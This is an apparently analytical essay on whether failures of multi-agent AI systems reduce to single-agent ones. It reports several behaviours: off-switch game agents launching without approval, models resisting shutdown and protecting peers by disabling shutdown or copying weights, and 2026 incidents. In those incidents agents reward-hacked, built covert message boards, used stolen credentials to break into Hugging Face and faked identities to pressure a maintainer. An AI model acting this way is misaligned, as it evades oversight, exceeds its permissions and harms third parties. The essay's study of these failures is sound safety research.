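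An agent is individually corrigible if, when all the other agents are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The definition for groups uses Nash equilibria, in which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, waiting is at least as good for each agent as its other options. Agrawal and colleagues count only equilibria in which no agent chooses at random.

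Agents that are corrigible alone stay corrigible together if the total value is the sum of the values of their actions, so that *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) = *u*₁ + *u*₂. The second agent's action then adds the same amount to the value of each of the first agent's options, so it can't change which one is best. This holds for any number of agents and almost any beliefs.

But values often don't add up. In the paper's main example, a firm has two possible advertising campaigns, an agent in charge of each, and a marketing manager who oversees both. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so

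*f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) = 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂.

Each agent believes that its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and that the other agent's is worth −0.48. Since *s* and *b* are both 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, so each agent would wait if the other campaign were off. The table shows each agent's expected payoff, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
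|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps its campaign | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do better by launching (0.41 instead of 0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10 instead of 0.03). Agent 1 still prefers to launch, because waiting would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both agents launching without approval is the only equilibrium, although each expects a better result if both wait.

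The agents end up there because if one waits while the other launches, the manager can run only the other's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. An agent can prevent this by launching.

Agrawal and colleagues generalise this with what they call the marginal contribution principle. If agent 2 acts, then agent 1's own action adds

*z* = *f*(*u*₁, *u*₂) − *u*₂,

and agent 1 waits exactly when its belief about *z* passes the single-agent test. In the advertising example, *z* is 0.4*u*₁ − 0.4*u*₂. Its mean is 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384, and its variance is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so the limit is 0.32/2 = 0.16. The mean is well above that, so agent 1 launches. For agent 2, the mean is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36. When values add up, *z* is just *u*₁, and an agent that waits alone also waits in company.

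### How easily corrigibility stops composing

Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case "knife-edge" because even small departures from it can break composition. Suppose two campaigns reinforce each other, so that running both is worth *u*₁ + *u*₂ + 0.15. An agent that expects its own campaign to be worth 0.4 waits when it is alone. If the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign would add 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it launches too. This can happen even if the two agents agree about everything, whereas in the 40/60 example they must disagree, because an agent wants to join a launch only if it thinks its own campaign is the better one.

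By the same calculation, "knife-edge" seems too strong for agents with some margin. An agent that expects its campaign to be worth 0.3 contributes 0.45 when the other launches, so it still waits. The agents in the 40/60 example had almost no margin, since their means were 0.48 and the limit was 0.5. That example also departs further from additivity. Each agent's estimates for the two campaigns differ by 0.96, but agent 1 would wait when the other launches only if its difference were at most 0.4, and agent 2 only if its difference were at most 0.6.

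The failure also depends on how much the agents distrust the manager. If they believed the manager never made mistakes, waiting would be at least as good as any other option, whatever the other agent did and however the values combined. The manager would always pick the best available outcome, and waiting leaves the most outcomes available. Agrawal and colleagues point this out for agents that know all the values, but it also holds for uncertain agents, because it is true for every set of values they might consider possible. In the advertising example, once *b* fell to about 0.42, each agent would wait even if the other launched. At that value, the manager would choose the worse of two options that differ by 1 about 8% of the time, compared with 27% when *b* is 1.

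However, agents can become less inclined to ask as their human overseer becomes more rational. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) found this in part of the range it examined, for two agents that were unsure whether their interests conflicted.

A group can also count as incorrigible even if it might not override anyone. In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose agents detect a threat to undersea cables. Each agent gets 6 if both wait for approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so which one occurs depends on what each agent expects the other to do. The group is incorrigible under the paper's definition because both acting is an equilibrium.

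### A stronger requirement that composes

Individual corrigibility is a weak requirement because it covers only situations in which every other agent is off. A stronger requirement is that an agent must prefer waiting whatever the others do. If every agent meets this requirement, no agent can gain by doing something else while the others wait, so everyone waiting is an equilibrium. In any other equilibrium, each agent would still find waiting at least as good as its alternatives. These are the two conditions for a corrigible group, so agents that each meet the stronger requirement form one, regardless of how many there are or how their values are combined.

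This argument follows directly from Agrawal and colleagues' definition, though they do not make it themselves. Their proof for additive values uses the same reasoning, first showing that individually corrigible agents would wait whatever the others did. The theorem therefore shows that one property of single agents does not compose, much as Spera's counterexample did, and a stricter property again takes its place.

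An engineer who knows how the actions combine could meet the stricter requirement. With the 40/60 split, if agent 1 values its own campaign at 0.48 on average, it would wait when agent 2 launches only if it values agent 2's campaign at between 0.08 and 0.88 on average. The engineer could check this without agent 2 present, and could check separately that agent 1 waits when agent 2 does. But the requirement now restricts what agent 1 may believe about a campaign it doesn't run, and a new budget split would change the range.

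The engineer could instead make deference unconditional by building an agent that treats its overseer as infallible or ranks deference above its task. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that one design that ranks deference first is corrigible in a version of the single-agent game. For the argument above, the agent would also have to keep that ranking when other agents go ahead without approval.

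Unconditional deference has drawbacks. For example, a car that treats every passenger as infallible would obey a toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent made more uncertain than the evidence warrants is more willing to wait but produces less value, and the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. A different approach trains agents to be neutral about how long they keep running. Thorstad (2026) makes a related objection to it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, pointing out that such an agent may pass up arbitrarily large benefits it could have produced by running longer.

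Human attention is also limited, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) focuses on how to allocate it. A marketing manager can easily decide on two campaigns, but if the pharmacy's 50 agents each asked for approval 20 times a day, and each decision took a minute, the daily approvals would take almost 17 hours. Dable-Heath and colleagues note that agents that depend on a human for every action are no longer autonomous. A company could reduce this workload by requiring unconditional deference only for actions that are hard to undo, but the guarantee would cover only those actions.

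### Why the stronger requirement is hard to test

"Whatever the others do" covers exponentially more situations as agents are added. If each agent has three options, an agent working with one other faces three possibilities, but an agent working with nine others faces 3⁹ = 19,683. Dable-Heath and colleagues warn that checking their conditions for corrigibility can require a prohibitive amount of computation as the number of agents and actions grows.

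Language models add a further difficulty because their behaviour changes with the task. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and ran 63,000 tests on seven models, one agent at a time. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply in 0.9% of tests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7% on another. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model will comply in another, even when it works alone.

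These tests measure whether an agent obeys an order to stop, while the off-switch game concerns the earlier decision of whether to give the human a chance to object. An agent could do well at one and badly at the other.

A tester also has to check that an agent doesn't defer to the wrong party. In further tests without signatures, Biyani and colleagues planted some shutdown requests in files that the agents read during a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests. Qwen stopped for none, but it also failed to comply with 47.5% of the ordinary requests on the same set of tasks. The signature check cut that failure rate to 11.7%. An agent required to defer unconditionally therefore needs a reliable way to tell who is asking.

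### From idealised agents to language models

Apart from the additive result, the paper's analysis covers two agents that move once and share a payoff. The human in the model knows the true value of every outcome and errs only in choosing between them, whereas real overseers often know less than the agents do. *The Oversight Game* cites earlier work in which private information led even aligned agents to resist shutdown, so some oversight failures can occur with only one agent.

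The agents in the model also know each other's beliefs but learn nothing from them. In the advertising example, each agent expects a loss from a campaign that it knows the other thinks well of, but neither considers that the other may have noticed something it missed. If they took each other's views into account, their estimates would move closer together, and the equilibrium in which both launch might disappear.

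Experiments with language models show a similar difference between agents alone and agents with peers, but probably for a different reason. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, had four models make decisions about their own shutdown, with and without mention of a peer. Mentioning a peer raised the rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash, though some models complied fully. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested eight models that knew about past interactions with another model. The models resisted their own shutdown more when this peer was present. They also protected the peer, in some cases by disabling the shutdown process or copying the peer's weights (the numbers that make up the model) to another server.

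The size of these effects is uncertain. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, confirmed that models protect peers, and protect cooperative peers more, but it did not confirm the original rates. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The models also protected human employees from dismissal about as much as they protected AI peers from shutdown. This looks more like protectiveness than the pre-emption in the off-switch game, where each agent acts because it expects the other to. These experiments don't test the theorem, but they suggest that shutdown tests should include other agents.

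### How the theorem fares on the three tests

The control for the cause test is one agent in charge of both campaigns. With agent 1's beliefs, its highest expected payoff is 0.49, which it gets by scrapping the second campaign and asking the manager about the first. It launches nothing without approval, so the unapproved launches result from dividing the decision between two agents. The control still has a fault, because it scraps the second campaign without asking.

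The result is less clear-cut when the campaigns reinforce each other. A lone agent that values each campaign at 0.4 expects 0.95 from running both. If it can present them to the manager as one proposal, the variance is 2 and the limit is 1, so it asks, because 0.95 is below the limit. If the manager could also approve just one campaign, there would be more ways to choose wrongly. Asking would then be worth about 0.93, less than the 0.95 from running both, so even the lone agent would launch both without asking. The cause test therefore counts against reduction in the main example, but in this variation the answer depends on whether the manager can approve just one campaign.

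The prediction test favours reduction if the tester simulates the other agents with scripted messages. An obvious choice is to tell each advertising agent that the other campaign is about to launch without approval. Each would then launch its own. By also trying the other two possibilities, the tester could work out every equilibrium without running the agents together. This method becomes impractical for large groups, and it can't show which equilibrium will occur if there are several, as in the undersea-cable example.

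Changing the agents one at a time also works in principle, because if each agent meets the stronger requirement, the group does too. In the advertising example, repairing agent 1 is enough. If agent 1 always waits, agent 2 prefers to wait too (0.40, versus 0.39 for launching). Repairing only agent 2 would fail, because agent 1 would still launch (0.41, versus 0.39 for waiting). Testing each agent with the other's campaign off would not reveal this difference, because both agents pass equally well.

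Whether such a repair leaves the system useful depends on how many decisions the human must then make. Agrawal and colleagues suggest preserving corrigibility by changing the system instead, arranging the work so that the combined value of the agents' actions is roughly the sum of their separate values. If the firm gave each campaign its own budget and audience, both agents would wait, even though neither had been changed.

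## The 2026 incidents of unauthorised coordination

Nearly all the failures discussed so far occurred in experiments whose designers decided how the agents could communicate. In two security tests in July 2026, agents that were supposed to work separately found their own ways to communicate. In the larger incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

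### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The agent proves success by retrieving secret data called a flag. Each agent had its own closed environment, but all could download software from the same internal store. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents had been using this store to leave one another notes since May. The first note came from a training run, where an agent needed a missing file and asked others to upload it if they found it.

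On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. On-call staff found that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic brought the store down. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. On 8 July, agents set up a new board by a different method.

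Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents used the new board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 10 July, one agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the public internet. The next day agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands and downloaded private code until the company shut them out on 13 July.

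OpenAI did not know that its agents were doing this (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own test on 20 July, after another internal alert, and said so publicly the next day.

The attack was also pointless. The agents had soon worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected a grader to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained that way. Most of the agents that joined the attack were looking for information about this grader. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

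Several conditions make the incident a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many tasks were probably impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898.

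Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring for these tests. OpenAI's account differs slightly. It says its general security monitoring was running and had raised the alert in June, but its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, which had mainly covered internal coding work, was missing. OpenAI estimates that the current version of its reasoning monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

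### Agents that were already cheating

The incident can be read as a result of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a test in a way its designers did not intend. A single agent can do that. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the other agents may mainly have helped it justify what it was doing anyway.

OpenAI's figures support this. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to use the board if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

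Agents had also overstepped alone during training. One had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site's interface had no setting for this. The agent discovered that its browser had excessive privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. Training rewarded it for succeeding. In May, another agent tried to get a missing file from Hugging Face with a stranger's exposed credentials. OpenAI mentions no help from other agents in either case. OpenAI also found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

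Even the habit of writing to other agents may come from how OpenAI trains each model. The company teaches its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they extended this habit to improvised channels. According to Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, was "not so surprised" that the agents had worked together, because collaboration between agents is a trend across the industry.

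### What the other agents added

The opposing reading starts from what the agents wrote as they joined the attack. One noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then wrote: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined it. Participation had been around 20% until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers.

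This resembles the conformity that researchers have measured in groups of agents, but the agents also had a practical reason to join. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as hoping to learn about the grader or gain access to it, 25 as mentioning an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers or the group. The researchers did not check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, newcomers joined more because of what the other agents had discovered than because of orders or loyalty.

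Some behaviour is harder to explain as reward-seeking. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can never see how the grading works. Several agents arranged for information about the grading to reach the board after they had stopped, at some risk to their own scores. An agent working alone could not benefit from this, because it would have stopped before the information arrived. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their attempts.

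Many of these volunteers thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated when others urged it to end its run, then reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Agents that believed this had little to lose by helping, but that doesn't explain why they helped.

None of the agents is known to have reported the others. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that it was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. One agent did refuse to join the attack because it was malicious. At least once, an objection on the board also restrained an agent. The agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating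 a person to gain access).

It is unclear how much further the agents got by working together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent probably could not have reached alone, but they add that this is hard to confirm without experiments and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the grader. Anderson cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated groups found about as many software flaws as independent agents using the same amount of computation. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where many agents can act before the defenders respond.

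The break-in itself fits either view. One agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's systems. But it had looked for the credentials because another agent had asked for them on the board, and a third agent was the first to run commands on the company's servers.

Anderson thinks the group made its members' failures worse, but says the strength of the effect is not yet clear and calls these claims "somewhat speculative". Anderson also expects groups that escape control to develop more ambitious goals than their members have. This group is little evidence for that, since it remained focused on passing a test.

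### Mythos 5 in the British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a smaller case of coordination later the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which AISI had seven models attack simulated computer networks. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

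One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them. Agents in later runs found and used them.

The most serious action needed only one agent, which tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI attributes the pressure to one agent using several false identities, although Anderson's summary describes Anthropic's agents as coordinating while they pressured the maintainer, which suggests a joint effort. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

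Here too, the testers had switched off the models' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. In others, an agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not tell how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It planned to have METR review the incident, and Anthropic planned to assess the transcripts itself.

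### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) studied agents in a setting closer to everyday use. Its six agents had email accounts, long-term memory, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with them, often trying to make them fail. The table sorts the kinds of failure the paper reports by whether a single agent interacting only with people could show them.

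| Failure | Possible with one agent? |
|---|---|
| Obeying people other than the agent's owner | Yes |
| Revealing sensitive information | Yes |
| Taking destructive actions on a computer | Yes |
| Reporting a task as finished when it was not | Yes |
| Falling for a false identity | Yes |
| Giving an outsider partial control of the system | Yes |
| Overloading a system, or repeating an action endlessly | Yes, though two agents can also keep each other going |
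| Passing unsafe practices to another agent | No |
| Spreading libel to other agents | No, but one agent could send the same libel to people |

In one case, a researcher asked an agent they didn't own to keep a secret, and then to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after the researcher twice approved a more drastic step, it reset its email program and lost access to its own mail. Another agent kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop.

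Most of the list therefore reduces to single-agent vulnerabilities by the cause test. But people started most of the agents' actions, so failures between agents had less opportunity to appear. The researchers also ignored the agent software's security advice, which warns against letting several people give instructions to one agent. They set out to show that such failures exist, not to measure how common they are.

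### What is missing without a control

A single incident proves that a failure can happen, but not that it required several agents. Nobody has published a single-agent control for either July incident.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board. Comparing those agents with the rest would probably overstate the board's effect. They mostly found the board because they had impossible tasks and were already probing the store, so they would probably have behaved worse even without it. A fairer comparison would take agents that were stuck on the same tasks and had probed the store equally, some before the board existed and some after. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report one.

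A new experiment could give the same tasks to one agent at a time, with the same total budget and no way to reach the other agents. It would need the research model, which OpenAI had barred even its own researchers from accessing when Wijk and colleagues investigated. Their remit also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. For now, the only account of the training comes from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

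On this evidence, the cause test gives a mixed result. Agents cheated, took over machines and used other people's credentials while apparently acting alone. But it took a group for one agent's experiments to inform others after it had stopped running. The scale of the attack probably also required a group, although a lone agent with the combined budget of all 700 might have achieved much of that scale.

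### Predicting and preventing the attack

Part of the attack was predictable from single-agent tests. A tester could have given one agent an impossible task and plenty of time, and would probably have seen it probe the store. A short test with solvable tasks would have revealed much less. The tester could also have planted a few scripted notes about an attack in progress, to see whether the agent joined in, ignored them or looked for a human to tell. By 27 June OpenAI's staff had seen the board, which gave them good reason to try this.

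Such a test could have shown that agents would join an attack, but it probably would not have identified the target. The agents chose Hugging Face after days of shared work on a grader that did not exist. Anderson similarly accepts that tests of one agent might bring out the same misconduct, but does not accept that they could show how a larger group would develop.

The remedy test favours reduction more than one might expect. Erasing the first board cut a connection between the agents, but they replaced it within days of the restart. Two changes that count as single-agent repairs look more promising. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and surrounding software from its coding product, and the tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to as little as 1% of its earlier level, or less. A second model that checks each agent's riskier actions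 would also have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the transcripts OpenAI tested.

OpenAI does not say whether the agents in these experiments could meet others that were already attacking, so the fix may be weaker in a group. Not every instruction will work, since the original task had already told the agents to use only the intended flaw. A rare failure can also still matter when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the same reduction applied to the 1,200 agents on the board, about a dozen would remain. They could still have started the board, since one agent was enough to do so, but they would have had far fewer discoveries to share.

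OpenAI is also making changes that do not depend on the agents' behaviour, such as stricter isolation and wider monitoring. It could remove much of the motive by dropping the impossible tasks, which would fix the test without changing the agents or their connections. AISI has less control over the channel its agents used, because GitHub is open to anyone, so it is restricting which parts of the internet agents can reach during a test.

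## What the cases share and where they differ

The table applies the three tests to each case. "Yes" means the failure reduces to a single-agent vulnerability by that test. Sabotage and price-fixing have separate rows because the evidence on them differs. Confidence depends mainly on whether anyone ran a suitable control and on how large and varied the experiments were.

| Case | Attacker needed? | Single-agent control | Cause test | Prediction test | Remedy test | Confidence |
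|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions that spread | Yes | Not run for an outbreak | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Mostly yes | Medium |
| Strong agent with a weaker reader | Yes | Run: the reader alone failed more often than the system | Mostly yes | Yes for rates, no for individual facts | Yes | High |
| Harmful task split into parts | Yes | Run: one agent completed the parts in separate contexts | Yes for one model, no for mixed pairs | Mostly yes | Mostly no | High |
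| Team that drops ethical limits | No | Run, with unequal budgets: one agent usually kept the limits | No for some models and tasks | No with ordinary tests | Mixed | Medium |
| Sabotage over one program | No | Not run | Unclear | Untested | Probably yes | Low |
| Prices kept high | No | Run: prices stayed near the competitive level when the rival did not cooperate | No | Partly | Mixed | Medium |
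| Wrong or harmful group view | No | Run for hidden facts: one agent with all the facts nearly always succeeded | No | Yes for lists of opinions, untested for discussions | Partly | Medium |
| Overriding the off switch | No | Calculated: one agent in charge of both campaigns asks first | No in the main example | Yes for small groups | Yes in principle | High for the proof, low for language models |
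| July 2026 incidents | No | Not run | Mixed | Partly | Probably yes | Low |

### Attackers, incentives and lost context

All three failures that need an attacker mostly reduce to single-agent vulnerabilities under the cause test. The attacker has to get an agent to obey an instruction, believe a forgery or answer a question, and some agent will usually do the same when it works alone. Four of the six failures that need no attacker do not reduce: the lost ethical limits, the high prices, the wrong group views and the launches without approval. These four come from incentives, or from information that one agent has and another needs.

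Part of this pattern comes from what researchers measure. Experiments on attacks usually count harmful acts, such as running malicious code, which one agent can perform alone. Experiments on markets or discussions measure prices or majorities, which by definition depend on several agents. The nine rows are also a small, non-random sample.

Some results don't fit the pattern. Split tasks need an attacker, but when only the user knows the goal, no agent has made a mistake that an engineer could fix without also turning away honest users. An attack's collective effect can also outlast it, as when stubborn agents shift a group's opinion and it stays changed after they leave.

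Some of the failures without an attacker are exceptions too. Much of what the agents did in the sabotage experiment and the July incidents looks like overeagerness or reward hacking, which single agents also show. Lost context does not always require a second agent either, because a single agent can lose an ethical limit when a summary replaces its instructions.

The cause of a failure does not reliably show how to fix it. Split-task failures usually have a single-agent cause, but fixing them requires a monitor that compares requests. A stricter requirement on each agent removes the off-switch failure, even though its cause is collective.

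Most of the results for the prediction test describe what a tester could have done, since few researchers have tried to forecast a group's behaviour from single-agent tests. De Marzo and colleagues, who did try, calculated tipping points from individual agents' responses to majorities, and these were close to those they observed in groups. All the results also apply only to the models tested. Reid and colleagues warn that a new model version can fundamentally change how a group behaves, and they recommend retesting any updated agent.

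### Comparisons that are not matched

A group and a single agent can differ in ways that have nothing to do with interaction, and the most common difference is budget. Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Sober Look at Agentic Misalignment in Automated Workflows*, report that groups took 12 to 13 times as long to respond as single agents. Suppose one agent writes a harmful but profitable plan 5% of the time. If it wrote 13 independent plans and kept the most profitable, the probability of at least one harmful plan would be

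1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49.

A group that explores as many options could look ten times as harmful without its members influencing one another at all.

Matching budgets can also remove a group's apparent advantage. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both the same number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for reasoning. On questions that required several steps, single agents did at least as well as groups across three model families. The paper's explanation uses a theorem from information theory. If *X* is the right answer, *C* is everything an agent has read and *M* is a message it writes from *C*, then the message can't contain more information about the answer than its source:

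*I*(*X*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *C*).

Every handoff between agents can therefore lose information but can't add any. This favours a single agent only if that agent can take in all the material at once.

Differences in the information and instructions that agents receive are harder to spot. In *Differences in Alignment Behaviour between Single-Agent and Multi-Agent AI Systems*, agents had to keep ten survivors of a simulated plane crash alive. A lone agent took command. In a team of three, agents contradicted one another about who was still alive, a failure that did not occur in the single-agent runs. But a separate language model narrated events to each agent and probably gave them inconsistent accounts. The lone agent may also have taken command because its instructions emphasised action over consensus.

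That experiment had only three runs per condition. Suppose some behaviour occurs in 30% of runs, whether agents work alone or together. The probability that it appears in at least one of three team runs and in none of three single-agent runs is

(1 − 0.7³) × 0.7³ ≈ 0.23.

Anyone who looks for many kinds of behaviour will find a few that seem to require a team of agents. The researchers acknowledge they can't tell whether the differences they found come from chance, the set-up or genuine emergence.

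A comparison can also mislead if it uses the wrong model. A mixed team's failure looks emergent when researchers compare the team only with its strongest member, as in the forged-records case. Jones and colleagues avoided this by testing each model alone, both on the whole task and on the task split into parts.

Refusals need similar care, because an agent that refuses everything gets an excellent safety score. Excluding refusals doesn't fully solve the problem, because a single agent may refuse the most harmful requests and leave only the milder ones for comparison. Shen and colleagues therefore also compared proposals within each scenario. On the request to sell more painkillers, with refusals excluded, single agents still scored 5.16 out of 7 for ethics, while teams scored 3.42.

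### Anthropic's bug-finding agents

An Anthropic experiment shows how much a mismatch can matter. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate on a shared forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic assigned parts of the code to agents that worked independently. Using Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, an apparent thirteenfold advantage.

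However, the group used 27 million tokens and the independent agents used 6.5 million. That makes 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3.2 for the independent agents, so the group's advantage shrinks to threefold.

The group also searched more widely. Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core code, but about half of the group's flaws were outside it. The group found about 133 flaws in the core code, or 4.9 per million tokens. This rate may be too low, because it includes tokens the group spent elsewhere. But the independent agents found so few flaws that the remaining difference could be due to chance. Anthropic says the two methods seem comparable within the core code.

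Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, and Anthropic concludes that the methods are largely complementary. Yet those 12 are more than half of what the independent agents found. The small overlap could also arise without any difference in method. If both searches had drawn at random from the same pool of flaws, an overlap of 12 would imply a pool of about

133 × 21/12 ≈ 233.

Two searches of these sizes would then share about 12 flaws even if neither group coordinated. A second run with independent agents would show how much overlap to expect.

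Coordination may still have helped in the experiment. The agents in the group built tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaws and chose where to search, and Anthropic expects coordinated groups to do better than uncoordinated ones in future. But the independent agents had less freedom to choose where to search, so some of the extra flaws the group found may have come from that freedom rather than from working together.

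### How often interaction gets the blame

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known count of multi-agent failures. Its list of 14 failure types was developed from seven popular systems and applied to 1,642 transcripts. Problems of system design made up 44.2% of the failures and inadequate checking of the results 23.5%. The other 32.3%, the share the count attributes to interaction, came from misalignment between agents.

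These categories don't correspond to the three tests. The design category includes agents that disobey the task description, repeat steps or don't know when to stop, all of which a single agent can do. The category for misalignment between agents includes an agent whose actions don't match its own reasoning, which can also happen with a single agent. Cemri and colleagues improved results by up to 15.6% by redesigning systems without changing the model, but this is ambiguous because a redesign can include better instructions for individual agents.

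Some group failures have mundane causes. *MASLab* (2025) examined an unusually poor result from one multi-agent system built on a mid-sized Qwen model. On two of three benchmarks, 53% and 57% of the failures occurred because the model did not follow the required output format. A count of failed group tasks would include these failures, even though a single agent could make the same error.

We also can't tell from counts of failures alone how much a behaviour contributes to failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, for example, covers only discussions that ended in a wrong answer. Agents may also ignore evidence or share information poorly in discussions that reach the right answer.

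Failures may be predictable from a system's design even when tests of its agents reveal little. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that how a group is organised may be enough to predict which of Cemri and colleagues' failure types it will show. In one of its cases, criticism from peers suppressed a correct minority view. In another, later agents in a chain did not check whether the earlier evidence had any substance. A third case did not fit neatly into any one type, so classifying failures is partly a matter of judgement.

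Ye and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which agents misunderstand their roles. An orchestrator may tell one agent to check strictly and another to make quick estimates, but describe the roles so vaguely that both fall back on the same general habits from training. Ye and colleagues prove that if two roles look similar enough to the agents, the agents choose different actions with probability at most a small number *δ*. When the roles require different actions, at least one agent must then choose wrongly with probability at least 1 − *δ*, which is 90% if *δ* is 0.1.

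This explanation blames both the model's general habits and the orchestrator's instructions. To test it, Ye and colleagues gave groups built on GPT-4o various kinds of help and measured the average change in accuracy on four benchmarks:

| Help given to the group | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another attempt | +0.2 points |
| General feedback | +1.3 points |
| GPT-4o's own review of the group's work | +0.5 points |
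| Specific feedback from a small model trained to find mistakes | +7.1 points |

Extra computation alone barely helped, so these groups seem to have lacked specific information about what had gone wrong. The last gain may be slightly smaller, because the paper gives two scores for one of the benchmarks. The small model also reads the record of the whole group's work, so it counts as a repair to the system under the remedy test.

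Without any help, groups beat single agents in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in seven, so these results don't show that groups are generally worse. Most of the losses involved GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. The largest was on physics problems, where GPT-4o scored 82.4% alone and 61.8% in a group.

### Calling a failure old because of its last step

Claims that a failure reduces to a known vulnerability can also mislead. Many failures end with an agent doing something familiar, such as obeying a planted instruction, but the steps that led there may be new.

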